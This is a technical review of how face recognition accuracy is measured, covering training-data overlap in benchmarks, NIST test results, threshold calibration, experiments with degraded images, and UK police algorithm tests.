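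The audit flagged 510 of 3,567 IJB-C subjects, or 14.3%. One reviewer examined 100 of the flagged subjects without seeing their scores. In 42 cases, the training image had no usable face. Of the other 58, the reviewer judged that 40 showed the same person. Weighted to represent all flagged subjects, the confirmation rate among usable cases was 69.2%, which implies that about 9.9% of IJB-C's subjects were in the training data. That share would be about 7% if all the unusable cases were false flags and about 11% if all were correct.

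The review also found dataset shift in the audit itself. The researchers had set the threshold on a different collection of images, at a false flag rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, IJB-C should have produced about four false flags, but a confirmation rate of 69.2% implies about 157, some forty times as many. Part of the reason is that the audit took the best of up to eight photographs for each IJB-C subject but used only one per person when setting the threshold. Damaged training images, such as blank or badly blurred crops, also resembled many different people. Thirty training images accounted for 184 of the 510 flags.

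The overlap depended largely on how a benchmark's builders found their subjects. Of five collections of people photographed with and without masks, the two built from lists of Chinese celebrities had 60.0% and 49.3% of their identities flagged. The three whose builders photographed the subjects themselves had between zero and 0.3% flagged.

### How overlap changes the error rates

IJB-C was too small for the main experiment, so Dai and colleagues used MS1MV3, another web collection, with 93,431 identities. The audit flagged 88.6% of them as present in WebFace42M. The researchers measured the FNMR of a network trained on WebFace42M, first using all the identities. They then removed the flagged people and any duplicates, leaving 10,102 identities. They reset the threshold to reach the same FMR and measured the FNMR again.

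| FMR | FNMR with everyone included | FNMR after removal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

The smaller number of people does not explain the increase. In 20 random samples of the same size, the false non-match rate at the lowest false match rate stayed between 1.24% and 1.87%.

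Overlap affects both mated and non-mated scores. Photographs of the same person get lower similarity scores if the network wasn't trained on that person, so unfamiliar people are missed more often even at an unchanged threshold. At the threshold for an FMR of one in a million, this raised the FNMR from 1.38% to 4.72%. Overlap also lowers the threshold, which depends on the highest non-mated scores, because training pushes the people in the training data apart and removes most of the very high scores between them. An FMR of one in a million required a threshold of 0.3386 with everyone included and 0.5267 without the shared people, and this increase raised the FNMR again, from 4.72% to 19.14%. At an FMR of one in ten thousand, the two thresholds were only 0.01 apart, which is why the bias was much smaller there.

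A buyer who keeps the lower threshold will get more false matches. For people the network had never seen, a threshold of 0.3386 falls between the thresholds that give an FMR of one in ten thousand and one in a million. A system set to falsely match one in a million pairs of strangers could therefore falsely match up to a hundred times as many. A buyer who notices this and raises the threshold will get the extra misses instead.

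The factor of 13.9 may include more than the effect of overlap. The random samples rule out sample size as the cause, but the people who remained after the removal may have had worse photographs. Someone in WebFace42M with only poor pictures in MS1MV3 could escape the audit and be counted as unseen. Remaining duplicates, with one person under two names, could also have raised the threshold. The researchers removed 549 surplus identities from the unflagged group by linking those with a similarity above 0.70, but less obvious duplicates would have stayed in. A network trained without any WebFace images could be tested on the same two groups to show how much harder the remaining photographs were, but all three networks in this experiment had been trained on all or part of WebFace. The evidence that the bias grows as the FMR falls is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

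Overlap can also distort comparisons between products. With everyone included, a public network missed 3.2 times as many mated pairs as the researchers' own network at a false match rate of one in a million. Removing the shared people reduced that ratio to 1.5.

### Too few people to measure rare errors

IJB-C is equivalent to only 2.7 million independent comparisons at an FMR of one in a million, too few to measure that rate reliably. Dai and colleagues reached this figure by resampling the subjects 1,000 times to estimate the variance of the measured FMR. They then calculated how many independent comparisons would have given the same variance, with $p$ as the true FMR:

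$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{p(1-p)}{\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{FMR}})}.$$

At a false match rate (FMR) of one in ten thousand, IJB-C's comparisons are equivalent to 1.21 million independent ones, which would produce about 121 false matches. At one in a hundred thousand, IJB-C yields about 15 false matches, which meets the looser rule of thumb of 10 but not the stricter one of 30. Researchers still publish IJB-C results at an FMR of one in a million.

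A larger benchmark solves this problem, but its error rates can still depend on which photographs the testers choose. Dai and colleagues built one with 150,000 people from WebFace42M, after removing everyone they had flagged as also being in MS1MV3, and tested a network trained on MS1MV3. With four random photographs of each person, the network's FNMR at an FMR of one in a million was 18.52%. With the first four photographs in each person's file, it was 0.85%. The threshold was nearly the same in both tests, but the first few photographs of a person were much more alike than random ones. The choice of photographs changed the error rate by a factor of 22, more than removing the shared people did in the earlier experiment. A benchmark result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the testers picked the images.

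Other researchers will struggle to check these results, because WebFace42M is no longer available from its official website. Dai and colleagues downloaded their copy in December 2024.

### NIST's tests in late 2026

NIST avoids some of these problems by keeping its test images secret. Developers send in their software and NIST runs it. The programme, now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, has separate tests for verification and search.

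The 2018 tests used mugshots, webcam pictures, surveillance frames and "wild" photographs. NIST (2021) added two tests based on travel. Both use a gallery of portraits that closely follow the international standard for such photographs. The probes come from airport immigration lanes in one test and registered-traveller kiosks in the other. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a results page from Neurotechnology, a participating developer, lists eight current search tests, with galleries of 1.6 million, 3 million or 12 million.

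Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale in latest NIST* gives the following results for one of the leading algorithms, which IDEMIA submitted in 2026. The gallery sizes are from Neurotechnology's list. The last column gives the share of mated searches that failed to return the right person. NIST's usual operating point for identification is an FPIR of 0.3%.

| Gallery | Probe | Gallery size | Searches missed |
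|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | Mugshot | 12 million | 0.05% |
| Visa portraits | Border photograph | 1.6 million | 0.13% |
| Mugshots | Webcam image | 1.6 million | 0.55% |
| Border photographs | Border photograph at least 10 years apart | 1.6 million | 1.21% |
| Visa portraits | Kiosk photograph | 1.6 million | 4.74% |
| Mugshots | Profile photograph | 1.6 million | 7.50% |

The algorithm missed about 95 times as many searches with kiosk photographs as with mugshots, and 150 times as many with profile photographs. It ranked first on mugshots, ninth on kiosk photographs and twenty-sixth on profile photographs. IDEMIA Public Security described the mugshot tests as among the benchmark's most "operationally significant", but a police force that mostly has profile photographs might do better with another product.

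The threshold matters even with excellent images. On the gallery of 12 million mugshots, the same algorithm missed 1.11% of searches when the FPIR was held at 0.1%. The people in the gallery are probably part of the reason. Grother notes that some non-mated searches in this test score as high as mated ones because of twins, siblings and people enrolled under two identities. A threshold high enough to exclude those candidates also excludes some correct matches.

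Verification results follow a similar pattern. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* reports that in September 2026 the four best algorithms had a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.20% on mugshots, with six more within 0.01 percentage points. The best algorithm on visa and border photographs had an FNMR of 0.14%. When one image came from a kiosk, most of the leading algorithms had rates between 3.7% and 4%. One newcomer had 0.53%, but Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, which covers October and November, ranks SenseTime first on kiosk images, even though SenseTime's September rate was 3.72%.

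NIST stopped accepting algorithms for its search tests on October 30, 2026 and planned to reopen them on November 30 with new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition identification tests reopen with new entry rules*. The new images will come from more kinds of camera, vary more in quality and span longer periods of ageing. Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* reported in October that NIST had not published their number or composition. New entrants must also achieve an FNMR of 2.5% or less on visa and border photographs at an FMR of one in a million. About three in ten of the algorithms with a published result at that FMR would fail. Passing is little evidence of how well an algorithm performs on a camera still.

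### The 9.3% figure

People who discuss facial recognition often repeat the claim that one leading algorithm's error rate rose from 0.1% on mugshots to 9.3% on pictures taken "in the wild". William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies popularized the comparison in a 2020 commentary, where he attributed it to NIST's vendor test. As usually quoted, the comparison omits the algorithm, the threshold, the gallery size and the type of error, so it can't be matched to a particular NIST result.

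The 2019 edition of NIST's search tests used 2.5 million "wild" photographs, mostly taken by photojournalists and amateurs. They were less controlled than mugshots, but they weren't surveillance footage. In 2018 NIST also searched wild photographs against other wild photographs, whereas police usually compare a poor probe with a good reference picture. If the 9.3% came from a test of this kind, both the probe and reference pictures were wild, so the figure does not isolate the effect of a bad probe. In any case, it isn't the proportion of matches that are wrong in police use.

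The figure is also more than six years old. IDEMIA's 2026 results support the same general point, and their algorithm, gallery size and type of error are known. The miss rate rises from 0.05% to 4.74% or 7.50% with worse images.

### Do benchmark scores misrepresent use on the street?

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, argue in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* that governments and companies justify facial recognition with accuracy figures as high as 99.95% that don't carry over to streets and stadiums. Their main complaint is image quality. They say 14% of NIST's dataset consists of webcam pictures, which they consider a poor substitute for footage with crowds, bad weather, motion blur, masks and sunglasses. They also point out that NIST's largest gallery has 12 million people, while some companies search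 hundreds of millions of faces from the internet. Their third objection is that test subjects do not represent the people cameras scan. For instance, the British police evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory had too few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody younger.

The objection about image quality is the strongest, and NIST's own results support it. Even a leading algorithm misses nearly one search in twenty with kiosk photographs, where people stand still and cooperate with the machine. Results could easily be worse with footage of people who don't know they are on camera. NIST tests such footage in a separate programme, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), so those results don't appear in the rankings that vendors usually advertise.

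But NIST's tests are more varied than the critique implies. They cover mugshots and webcam, border, kiosk and profile photographs, and NIST publishes the results for each. A buyer who quotes only the mugshot score ignores most of this evidence and misuses the benchmark. The argument about gallery size is also weaker than it looks, at least for galleries of up to 12 million images. IDEMIA's algorithm missed 0.05% of mugshot searches with both 1.6 million and 12 million images. This doesn't show what would happen with hundreds of millions, where the threshold would have to be higher to keep false matches rare.

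Developers can't train on NIST's secret test images or tune their software to them, so NIST's scores are harder to inflate than scores on LFW or IJB-C. But outside researchers can't audit the images as Dai and colleagues audited IJB-C, so they have to trust NIST's account of the images and their labels.

Accuracy has also improved enough to make old failures a poor guide to current algorithms. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with later photographs. In 2023, algorithms ranked him first even when his head was turned 60 degrees, and in 2026 they did so even when he was in full profile. This test used only one man's photographs, but the benchmark also shows improvement. In one year, the miss rate of IDEMIA's algorithm fell by 41% on visa and border photographs and by half on border photographs taken at least ten years apart. It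 fell by only 8%, from 5.16% to 4.74%, on kiosk photographs, which are among the image types that most resemble difficult real-world conditions.

Canmetin and colleagues also cite wrongful stops and arrests as evidence that the technology is less accurate in use. These cases prove that serious errors happen, but they can't establish an error rate without the number of searches. To measure that rate, the researchers propose giving independent experts secure access to data from working systems. This would be more informative than adding webcam pictures to a benchmark, if someone could confirm who was in the images.

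### Applying a benchmark to one system

NIST's tests of demographic differences show how much a result can depend on the gallery. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes how testers used high-quality application photographs to search border photographs of about 350,000 people. Compared with the FPIR for East European women, the rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women in one example and about 19 times as high for West African women in another.

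These ratios depend on both the algorithm and the number of people in each group. The gallery had 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches come mostly from a woman's own group and the FPIR rises in proportion to the group's size, equal groups would reduce the first ratio from 200 to about 60 and increase the second from 19 to about 50. NIST therefore cautions that its FPIR figures don't generalise to other galleries, though they are useful for comparing algorithms on this one.

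Even if a police force recalculated a benchmark's error rates for its own gallery, the rates would still be based on good photographs. An audit of a public benchmark can't show how much these rates would change with images from the force's own cameras. It also can't show whether training data inflated the vendor's scores unless the vendor discloses whose faces it trained on.

The benchmark also leaves out how police staff check the candidates the algorithm returns. Two forces could use the same algorithm, threshold and gallery, yet accuse different numbers of innocent people because one checks candidates more carefully.

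## Experiments that change the images or move the threshold

NIST's mugshots and kiosk photographs differ in camera, pose, lighting and subjects, so comparing error rates on the two sets doesn't show which difference matters. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one property of the images, such as sharpness, and keep the people, the gallery and the algorithm the same. They can also leave the images unchanged and apply a threshold set on another dataset.

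### Early tests of altered faces

*An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (Norman, Agarwal and Farid, 2023) describes a test modelled on a police line-up. The algorithm compared a probe with six mugshot-style photographs, one of which showed the same person. The other five showed the people in the dataset whose embeddings were most similar to that person's. The algorithm succeeded if it gave the right photograph the highest score, so guessing would succeed one time in six.

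Researchers tested two networks, FaceNet and ArcFace, on photographs of 10,575 real people and on 200,000 computer-generated images of 8,000 invented people. FaceNet's accuracy was 73.1% on the real faces and 75.5% on the generated ones, while ArcFace's was 82.7% and 95.6%. Earlier publications had reported accuracies of 95% to 99% for both networks.

Much of that drop comes from the lookalikes. When the researchers replaced the five closest lookalikes with less similar people, FaceNet's accuracy on synthetic faces rose from 75.5% to 94.9% with the same probes. Changing the probes had a smaller effect. ArcFace's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.4% when the probes combined a turned head and low light with dark glasses or a mask. Tested separately, glasses and masks reduced accuracy the most, and low light barely reduced it.

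The same amount of blur or noise also affected real and synthetic faces differently, so Norman and colleagues had to adjust the strength of each degradation to get the same accuracy on both. A test on synthetic faces therefore doesn't directly give an error rate for real ones. Because the right person was in every line-up, the experiment also couldn't measure how often a system picks out an innocent person when the culprit is absent.

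In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested many more systems, 19 open models and three commercial services, on many more kinds of change. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.) They altered the photographs in three public benchmarks in 30 ways, each at five strengths. Twenty were corruptions, such as fog, blur and digital noise, and ten were changes in appearance, such as age, expression and head pose.

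Every open model was at least 98.2% accurate on the original LFW pairs. Averaged over the corruptions, the models' accuracy ranged from 84.6% to 95.2%. Averaged over the changes in appearance, it ranged from 94.8% to 97.5%. The worst corruption was salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white and reduced one model's accuracy to 59.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Accuracy on clean images poorly predicted accuracy on corrupted ones. TopoFR, a recent model, was 99.8% accurate on clean images and 92.5% on corrupted ones, while ArcFace had 99.5% and 95.2%. FaceNet, a 2015 model, was the most accurate on out-of-focus images, at 94.3%. A buyer who compared these models only on clean images could easily choose a worse one for a poor camera.

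Kang and colleagues reported accuracy over equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs, which doesn't separate missed matches from false matches. Police would need to know the rate of each, because an accuracy of 90% could mean that a system missed one in five mated pairs and made no false matches, or that it falsely matched one in five non-mated pairs and missed no mated pairs.

### Degraded probes in a search

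Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, measured both errors. They drew a gallery of 167 faces and a set of 167 probes from about 50,000 synthetic faces. Of the probes, 83 were in the gallery and 84 were not. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution one at a time, and searched with ArcFace at the threshold its developers recommended. They repeated the whole procedure 256 times.

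Misses increased as image quality fell, most of all with blur and low resolution. False positives were most common near the original quality and generally became rarer as it fell, though low contrast or excessive brightness could also produce many. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. Both errors were generally more common for women and for Black people, and Black women were affected most.

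Cuellar and colleagues warn that false positives are most likely when an image looks ideal, which is also when investigators are least likely to doubt the result. A match from a good image may still be at least as trustworthy as one from a bad image, because good images also produce many more correct matches. The value of a match depends on the ratio of the correct-match rate to the false-positive rate.

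They also conclude that, even in the worst conditions, the technology is much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. The experiment is too easy to support this. Probes of people in the gallery appear to have been edited copies of the gallery pictures, whereas a real camera still and a mugshot are taken on different days with different cameras. The gallery was also about a thousandth the size of the one in the National Physical Laboratory's police test.

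Pangelinan and colleagues used real mugshots and a larger gallery. Their probes were pictures of 2,123 Black men. They either blurred these pictures or shrank them and enlarged them again. One of their galleries had two photographs each of 12,926 people. With the original probes, a threshold of 0.495 balanced the two errors. The system missed 0.2% of enrolled people and falsely accepted the same share of people who weren't in the gallery. With probes shrunk to 18 by 18 pixels, the system accepted only 33% of enrolled people at the same threshold, and with probes shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels it accepted 0.9%. It accepted almost nobody who wasn't in the gallery.

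*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* found more false positives with degraded probes, probably because blur lowers most scores but lowers mated scores more. A system with a fixed threshold then rejects nearly everyone. If the operator lowers the threshold to find more people, or reads a candidate list without any threshold, strangers appear among the results more often. Whether poor images cause false matches therefore depends partly on how the operator responds to low scores.

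These experiments identify causes well, but the exact rates may not apply to police work. The 14-by-14-pixel images in Pangelinan and colleagues' study had about five pixels between the eyes, compared with about 200 in the National Physical Laboratory's test of the police system. Real camera stills are often better than those small images, but they combine blur with a turned head, shadows and compression. The study also covered only one demographic group, and its largest gallery had about 52,000 images. Up to that size, image quality affected the results far more than gallery size did, but that could change in a gallery of millions of people.

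Most of the experiments also used open models, and a police force's commercial algorithm may cope better with blur. But the three commercial services that Kang and colleagues tested did badly on corrupted images too, mostly because they failed to find a face.

### Setting a threshold on one dataset and using it on another

The European Union's Entry/Exit System uses faces and fingerprints to check travellers from outside the EU. Its rules require the central matching service to have a false non-match rate (FNMR) below 1% at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.05%. The rules don't specify how member states should set the thresholds for their own checks of a traveller's face against a travel document. Privacy law and logistics make it hard to collect real travellers' photographs for setting these thresholds, so synthetic faces are an attractive substitute.

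Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, tested whether thresholds set on synthetic faces work on other images. The test used EdgeFace, a small network designed for portable devices, which is 99.8% accurate on LFW. The two synthetic datasets were FLUXSyn-ID, which has document-style and live images of 14,889 invented people, and Syn-Multi-PIE, which has images of 10,000 invented people with controlled changes of pose and lighting.

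Apila compared 100 million pairs of different people within each dataset and set thresholds for five target FMRs. For a target of 0.10%, the threshold was 0.492 for FLUXSyn-ID and 0.640 for Syn-Multi-PIE. Apila then applied each dataset's thresholds unchanged to the other dataset.

| Target FMR | FLUXSyn-ID thresholds on Syn-Multi-PIE: FMR | FNMR | Syn-Multi-PIE thresholds on FLUXSyn-ID: FMR | FNMR |
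|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 2.390% | 0.073% | 0.0006% | 0.208% |
| 0.05% | 1.558% | 0.170% | 0.0002% | 0.535% |
| 0.01% | 0.574% | 0.787% | below 0.0002% | 3.066% |
| 0.005% | 0.370% | 1.330% | below 0.0002% | 5.36% |
| 0.001% | 0.132% | 3.687% | below 0.0002% | 13.96% |

When the FLUXSyn-ID thresholds were too low for the new data, the FMR was 24 times the target at the loosest setting and 132 times at the strictest, the same pattern as in the bell-curve model. In the other direction, the thresholds were too high, so false matches almost disappeared and misses rose to 14%.

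The average scores help to explain the direction. Images of two different people had an average similarity of 0.199 in Syn-Multi-PIE and 0.107 in FLUXSyn-ID. Because the network scored the invented people in Syn-Multi-PIE as more alike, a threshold that separates them is stricter than necessary for FLUXSyn-ID.

In the two collections of real photographs, different people had an average similarity of only 0.015, so both sets of synthetic thresholds were too strict. This did little harm with controlled frontal portraits of 994 people from the Color FERET collection. The FLUXSyn-ID threshold set for an FMR of 0.10% gave an actual FMR of 0.0007%, and even the strictest FLUXSyn-ID threshold missed only 0.219% of mated pairs. The strictest Syn-Multi-PIE threshold missed 5.9%.

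The other real collection, CFPW, has 500 people photographed with widely varying expressions and lighting. False matches were again very rare, at 0.0005% or less. But the Syn-Multi-PIE thresholds rejected 28% of genuine pairs at the loosest target and 68% at the strictest. Genuine pairs had an average similarity of 0.692, below the strictest threshold of 0.725. Thresholds from the two synthetic datasets combined rejected between 14% and 53% of genuine pairs.

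A transferred threshold can therefore be too low or too high, depending on the pair of datasets. An agency can't fix this by always raising the threshold, because at a border that could reject most genuine travellers. It also can't assume that a threshold is safe because it worked on one collection of real photographs, since the thresholds that did little harm on Color FERET did much worse on CFPW.

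Apila also tested morphs, which are blends of two people's photographs that might let both use one passport. The system accepted 73.4% of 2,175 morphs as the less similar of the two people when it used the FLUXSyn-ID threshold for an FMR of 0.10%, and 13.6% when it used the Syn-Multi-PIE threshold for the same target. Two agencies could therefore state the same target and have very different protection against this fraud.

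Apila recommends synthetic data for preliminary calibration and representative real photographs for the final threshold. This is sensible, but the published comparisons don't include a threshold set on one collection of real photographs and used on another, so they don't show how much better real photographs would work. The study also used only one small network and didn't model differences between cameras.

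### Resetting the threshold on local images

The most direct fix is to measure the errors again. A police force would collect probes from its own cameras, establish who is in them, search for each person with and without their pictures in the gallery, and use the scores to choose a new threshold.

Pangelinan and colleagues calculated the best results that adjusting the threshold could achieve, using the true answers to set a separate threshold for each gallery and level of image quality. They also tested a method that needs no threshold. Ten copies of a network called AdaFace, each trained from a different random starting point, search the gallery separately, and the system accepts a candidate only if all ten rank the same person first. The table gives the results for the gallery of 12,926 people.

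| Probe | Method | Enrolled people accepted | Absent people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original threshold | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Original | Ten networks agree | 100% | 6.1% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | Original threshold | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | Reset threshold | 89.5% | 10.8% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | Ten networks agree | 84.2% | 3.3% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | Original threshold | 0.9% | 0.0% |
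| 14 × 14 pixels | Reset threshold | 64.4% | 34.9% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | Ten networks agree | 33.0% | 1.6% |

Lowering the threshold, from 0.495 to 0.373 and then to 0.322, made the system usable again at 18 by 18 pixels. At 14 by 14, it accepted a candidate for a third of the people who weren't in the gallery. Even for enrolled people, the accepted candidate was the right person only 66% to 84% of the time, depending on the gallery. Changing the threshold can rebalance the errors but can't restore detail lost from the image. Pangelinan and colleagues chose thresholds that made the two error rates equal. A police force could choose a higher threshold, but it would miss more people.

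Agreement between networks avoided false accusations better than the reset threshold did. At 14 by 14 pixels, it was about 21 times as likely to accept an enrolled person as an absent one, while the reset threshold was less than twice as likely. When all ten networks agreed on an enrolled person, they had the right one at least 97% of the time. The method also worked at every level of image quality without adjustment, which a user with unfamiliar images needs.

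However, the method missed two-thirds of enrolled people at the lowest resolution. With good probes, it falsely accepted 6.1% of absent people, about 30 times as many as the threshold did. The ten networks also had the same design and training data. In a gallery of millions, all ten might pick the same lookalike more often, and nobody has yet tested the method at that scale.

Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, used a different clue, the ranks of the top candidate's other photographs, to judge whether the person being searched for was in the gallery. Many people in police galleries have several photographs. If the top candidate is the right person, that person's other photographs should also rank near the top. If the top candidate is a stranger who happens to have a similar expression or beard in one picture, the others should rank much lower. The researchers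 trained a small neural network to make this judgment from the ranks of three other photographs.

With AdaFace and pictures of African-American men, this classifier was right for 97.7% of original probes, 97.4% of blurred ones and 93.3% of low-resolution ones. A score threshold was right for 71% to 72%. The comparison favours the classifier, because the researchers set the threshold for a false positive rate of one in 10,000 rather than for the best overall accuracy. They also trained a separate classifier for each demographic group and image condition, so the results don't show how well a classifier would work on a kind of image it wasn't trained on. With FaceNet and low-resolution probes, the method did little or no better than guessing.

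### Refusing poor images

A system can also measure image quality and refuse to search when the quality is too low. The measure may be simple, such as the number of pixels between the eyes, or come from a neural network. AdaFace, for example, uses the length of the embedding as an approximate measure of quality during training. Surveillance video often provides several frames to choose from, and *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* describes discarding the poor ones as the obvious approach.

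The commercial services in Kang and colleagues' experiment often returned no result because they couldn't detect a face. On average, Aliyun's service rejected 35% of corrupted samples, iFLYTEK's 26% and Tencent's 20%. Aliyun's was about 99% accurate on the samples it accepted, averaged over the corruptions for which it accepted any. Its accuracy on corrupted images drops to 64% if every refusal counts as an error, but in a police search a refusal is often much less harmful than a wrong name.

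Rejecting images helps only if the system rejects the ones it would get wrong. iFLYTEK's service rejected only 1.2% of out-of-focus images and was wrong on 11.4% of the rest. Tencent's rejected 86% of samples with salt-and-pepper noise but was wrong on a third of those it accepted. A face detector checks whether an image contains a face, and a face can be easy to detect but too blurred to identify.

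A buyer who wants to rely on refusals therefore needs to know, for each kind of image, the share of probes the system refuses and the error rates on the rest. The error rates should separate misses from false matches, which Kang and colleagues' accuracy figures don't do. Staff also need to leave the check on. Cuellar and colleagues turned off their software's requirement to detect a face so that they could test every image, and an impatient investigator might want to do the same.

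### Making the score depend on image quality

Instead of refusing a poor image, a system can treat it as weaker evidence. In one approach, the network gives an estimate $\mu_k$ for each number in the embedding and a variance $\sigma_k^2$, which is larger when the image leaves more doubt. A common way to compare two such embeddings is

$$s=-\frac12\sum_k\left[\frac{(\mu_k-\mu_k')^2}{\sigma_k^2+\sigma_k'^2}+\ln(\sigma_k^2+\sigma_k'^2)\right],$$

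where the primes mark the second image. The first term penalises differences between the estimates, but less so when the variances are large. The second penalises large variances, so a badly blurred probe can't get a very high score even if the estimates agree exactly.

Pangelinan and colleagues list these probabilistic embeddings among several methods for combining a person's photographs. They note that these methods reliably improve accuracy on collections with varied pose and quality, but don't solve the problem of deciding whether a person is in the gallery. The combined score still needs a threshold. The network also learned to estimate the variance from its training images, so its estimates may be wrong for kinds of damage those images didn't include.

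Another approach keeps the ordinary score but changes how the system converts it into a likelihood ratio. The examiner measures the probe's quality, collects mated and non-mated reference pairs of similar quality, and calculates the ratio from their scores. *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* applies a version of this to video by pairing images according to several features, including quality.

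The choice of reference pairs can reverse the meaning of a score. In the earlier bell curves, non-mated scores are centred on 0 and mated scores on 7.75 for sharp images, so a score of 3 is about 880 times more probable if the images show different people. Suppose blur moves the centre of the mated scores to 4 and doesn't change the non-mated scores. A score of 3 is then about 55 times more probable if the images show the same person. An examiner who used sharp reference pairs for a blurred probe would dismiss a useful lead.

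The *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* describes a shift in forensic practice from conclusions such as "it is a match" to likelihood ratios, which European forensic institutes and an international standard recommend. But a laboratory may have few labelled images with the same mixture of blur, angle and compression as the probe.

Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, instead adjust the conversion from similarity score to match probability for the kind of face. Two pairs of images with the same score can have different chances of showing the same person, because networks separate some kinds of faces better than others. Brown and Russell therefore train a model to predict the probability of a match from the score and the midpoint of the two embeddings, which indicates what kind of faces are being compared.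 The method doesn't need anyone's ethnicity or sex as an input.

The results were mixed. On RFW, a benchmark with pairs from four ethnic groups, one version raised the share of mated pairs that an ArcFace network accepted at an FMR of 0.1% from 61.7% to 64.9%. With a different network, MagFace, the same version lowered the share from 49.6% to 46.6%. On LFW, the most flexible version, a neural network with about 527,000 adjustable numbers, reduced the share that AdaFace accepted from 88.7% to 47.0%, possibly because LFW, with 6,000 pairs, had too few to train it on.

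In these tests, Brown and Russell trained the conversion on part of each benchmark and tested it on the rest, so the test pairs were new but came from the same source as the training pairs. They list distribution shift among the reasons why a fitted model may fail to be calibrated for every group. Their results are evidence that a score alone leaves out useful information, but they don't show that the repair would still work with a different camera.

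### Adapting the gallery or the network

When probe images change in a known way, the gallery images can be edited to match. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) reports that adding synthetic sunglasses to every gallery image recovered about 38% of the accuracy lost when people in the probes wore sunglasses, with no retraining. Adding more images of people in sunglasses to the training data also greatly reduced the errors. Both fixes work only for problems that someone has already identified.

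More general defences have done less well. Kang and colleagues tested ten models with methods designed to resist deliberate attacks, such as training on maliciously altered images or randomly resizing each picture before recognition. They found only limited improvements on corrupted images.

A network can also adjust itself to the images it receives. In *Lightweight Test-time Adaptation for Robust Out-of-distribution Face Recognition in Web Services*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2025) adapted a method called Tent to do this. Many networks contain layers that rescale the values passing through them, using averages and variances from the training images. If all the new images are noisy or dark, those figures are wrong. The method recalculates them from the new images, without needing to know who is in the pictures, and leaves the network's learned weights unchanged.

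Seo and colleagues tested it on existing benchmarks and on 700 photographs of 70 Korean celebrities, most of them over 60, a group that is rare in other datasets. They added ten kinds of artificial corruption and report accuracy gains of up to 41.5% under the most severe corruption. These gains don't show whether false matches became rarer. The Korean collection also has only about 240,000 possible pairs of images of different people, which is too few to measure rare false matches.

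Adapting the network can also change the score for the same pair of images, so the old threshold no longer has a known FMR. Gallery embeddings from the original network may not be comparable with probe embeddings from the adapted one. An agency could recompute the gallery embeddings and test the adapted system on labelled images, but a system that keeps adapting would need repeated testing.

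## Tests of police systems and counts from live use

Most of the experiments with altered faces used open research models, but police forces buy commercial products. Britain's National Physical Laboratory has tested several of these products on largely the same photographs, so their results are fairly easy to compare. Forces that use live facial recognition also publish counts of false alerts, which cover far more people than any test with volunteers could.

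### The Police National Database algorithm

British police run about 25,000 facial searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test by the National Physical Laboratory. The searches cover about 19 million pictures of people in custody and use Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how version 5.5 of this software performed on photographs of 401 volunteers.

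The volunteers were actors and extras from agencies, plus teenage police cadets. In 2022, London's Metropolitan Police had collected four kinds of picture of each volunteer: custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures like those officers take in the street, ordinary camera pictures and selfies. The laboratory put one portrait of each volunteer into a gallery with about 180,000 real custody pictures of some 116,000 people. This set was split about equally among six groups, Asian, Black and White women and men. The testers used the volunteers' remaining 3,513 pictures as probes for the mated searches. For 3,914 non-mated searches, they used all the volunteers' pictures and left the person's own portrait out of the gallery.

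With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches. It ranked the right person second in two others and could not process the picture in the remaining search. The next table gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) with a threshold.

| Threshold | Non-mated searches that returned somebody (FPIR) | Mated searches that returned the right person (TPIR) |
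|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 finds seven more of every hundred enrolled people, but about one in 37 non-mated searches (searches for people who are not enrolled) then returns a false candidate. Lowering it to 0.7 finds less than one more person per hundred, and a third of non-mated searches then return a false candidate.

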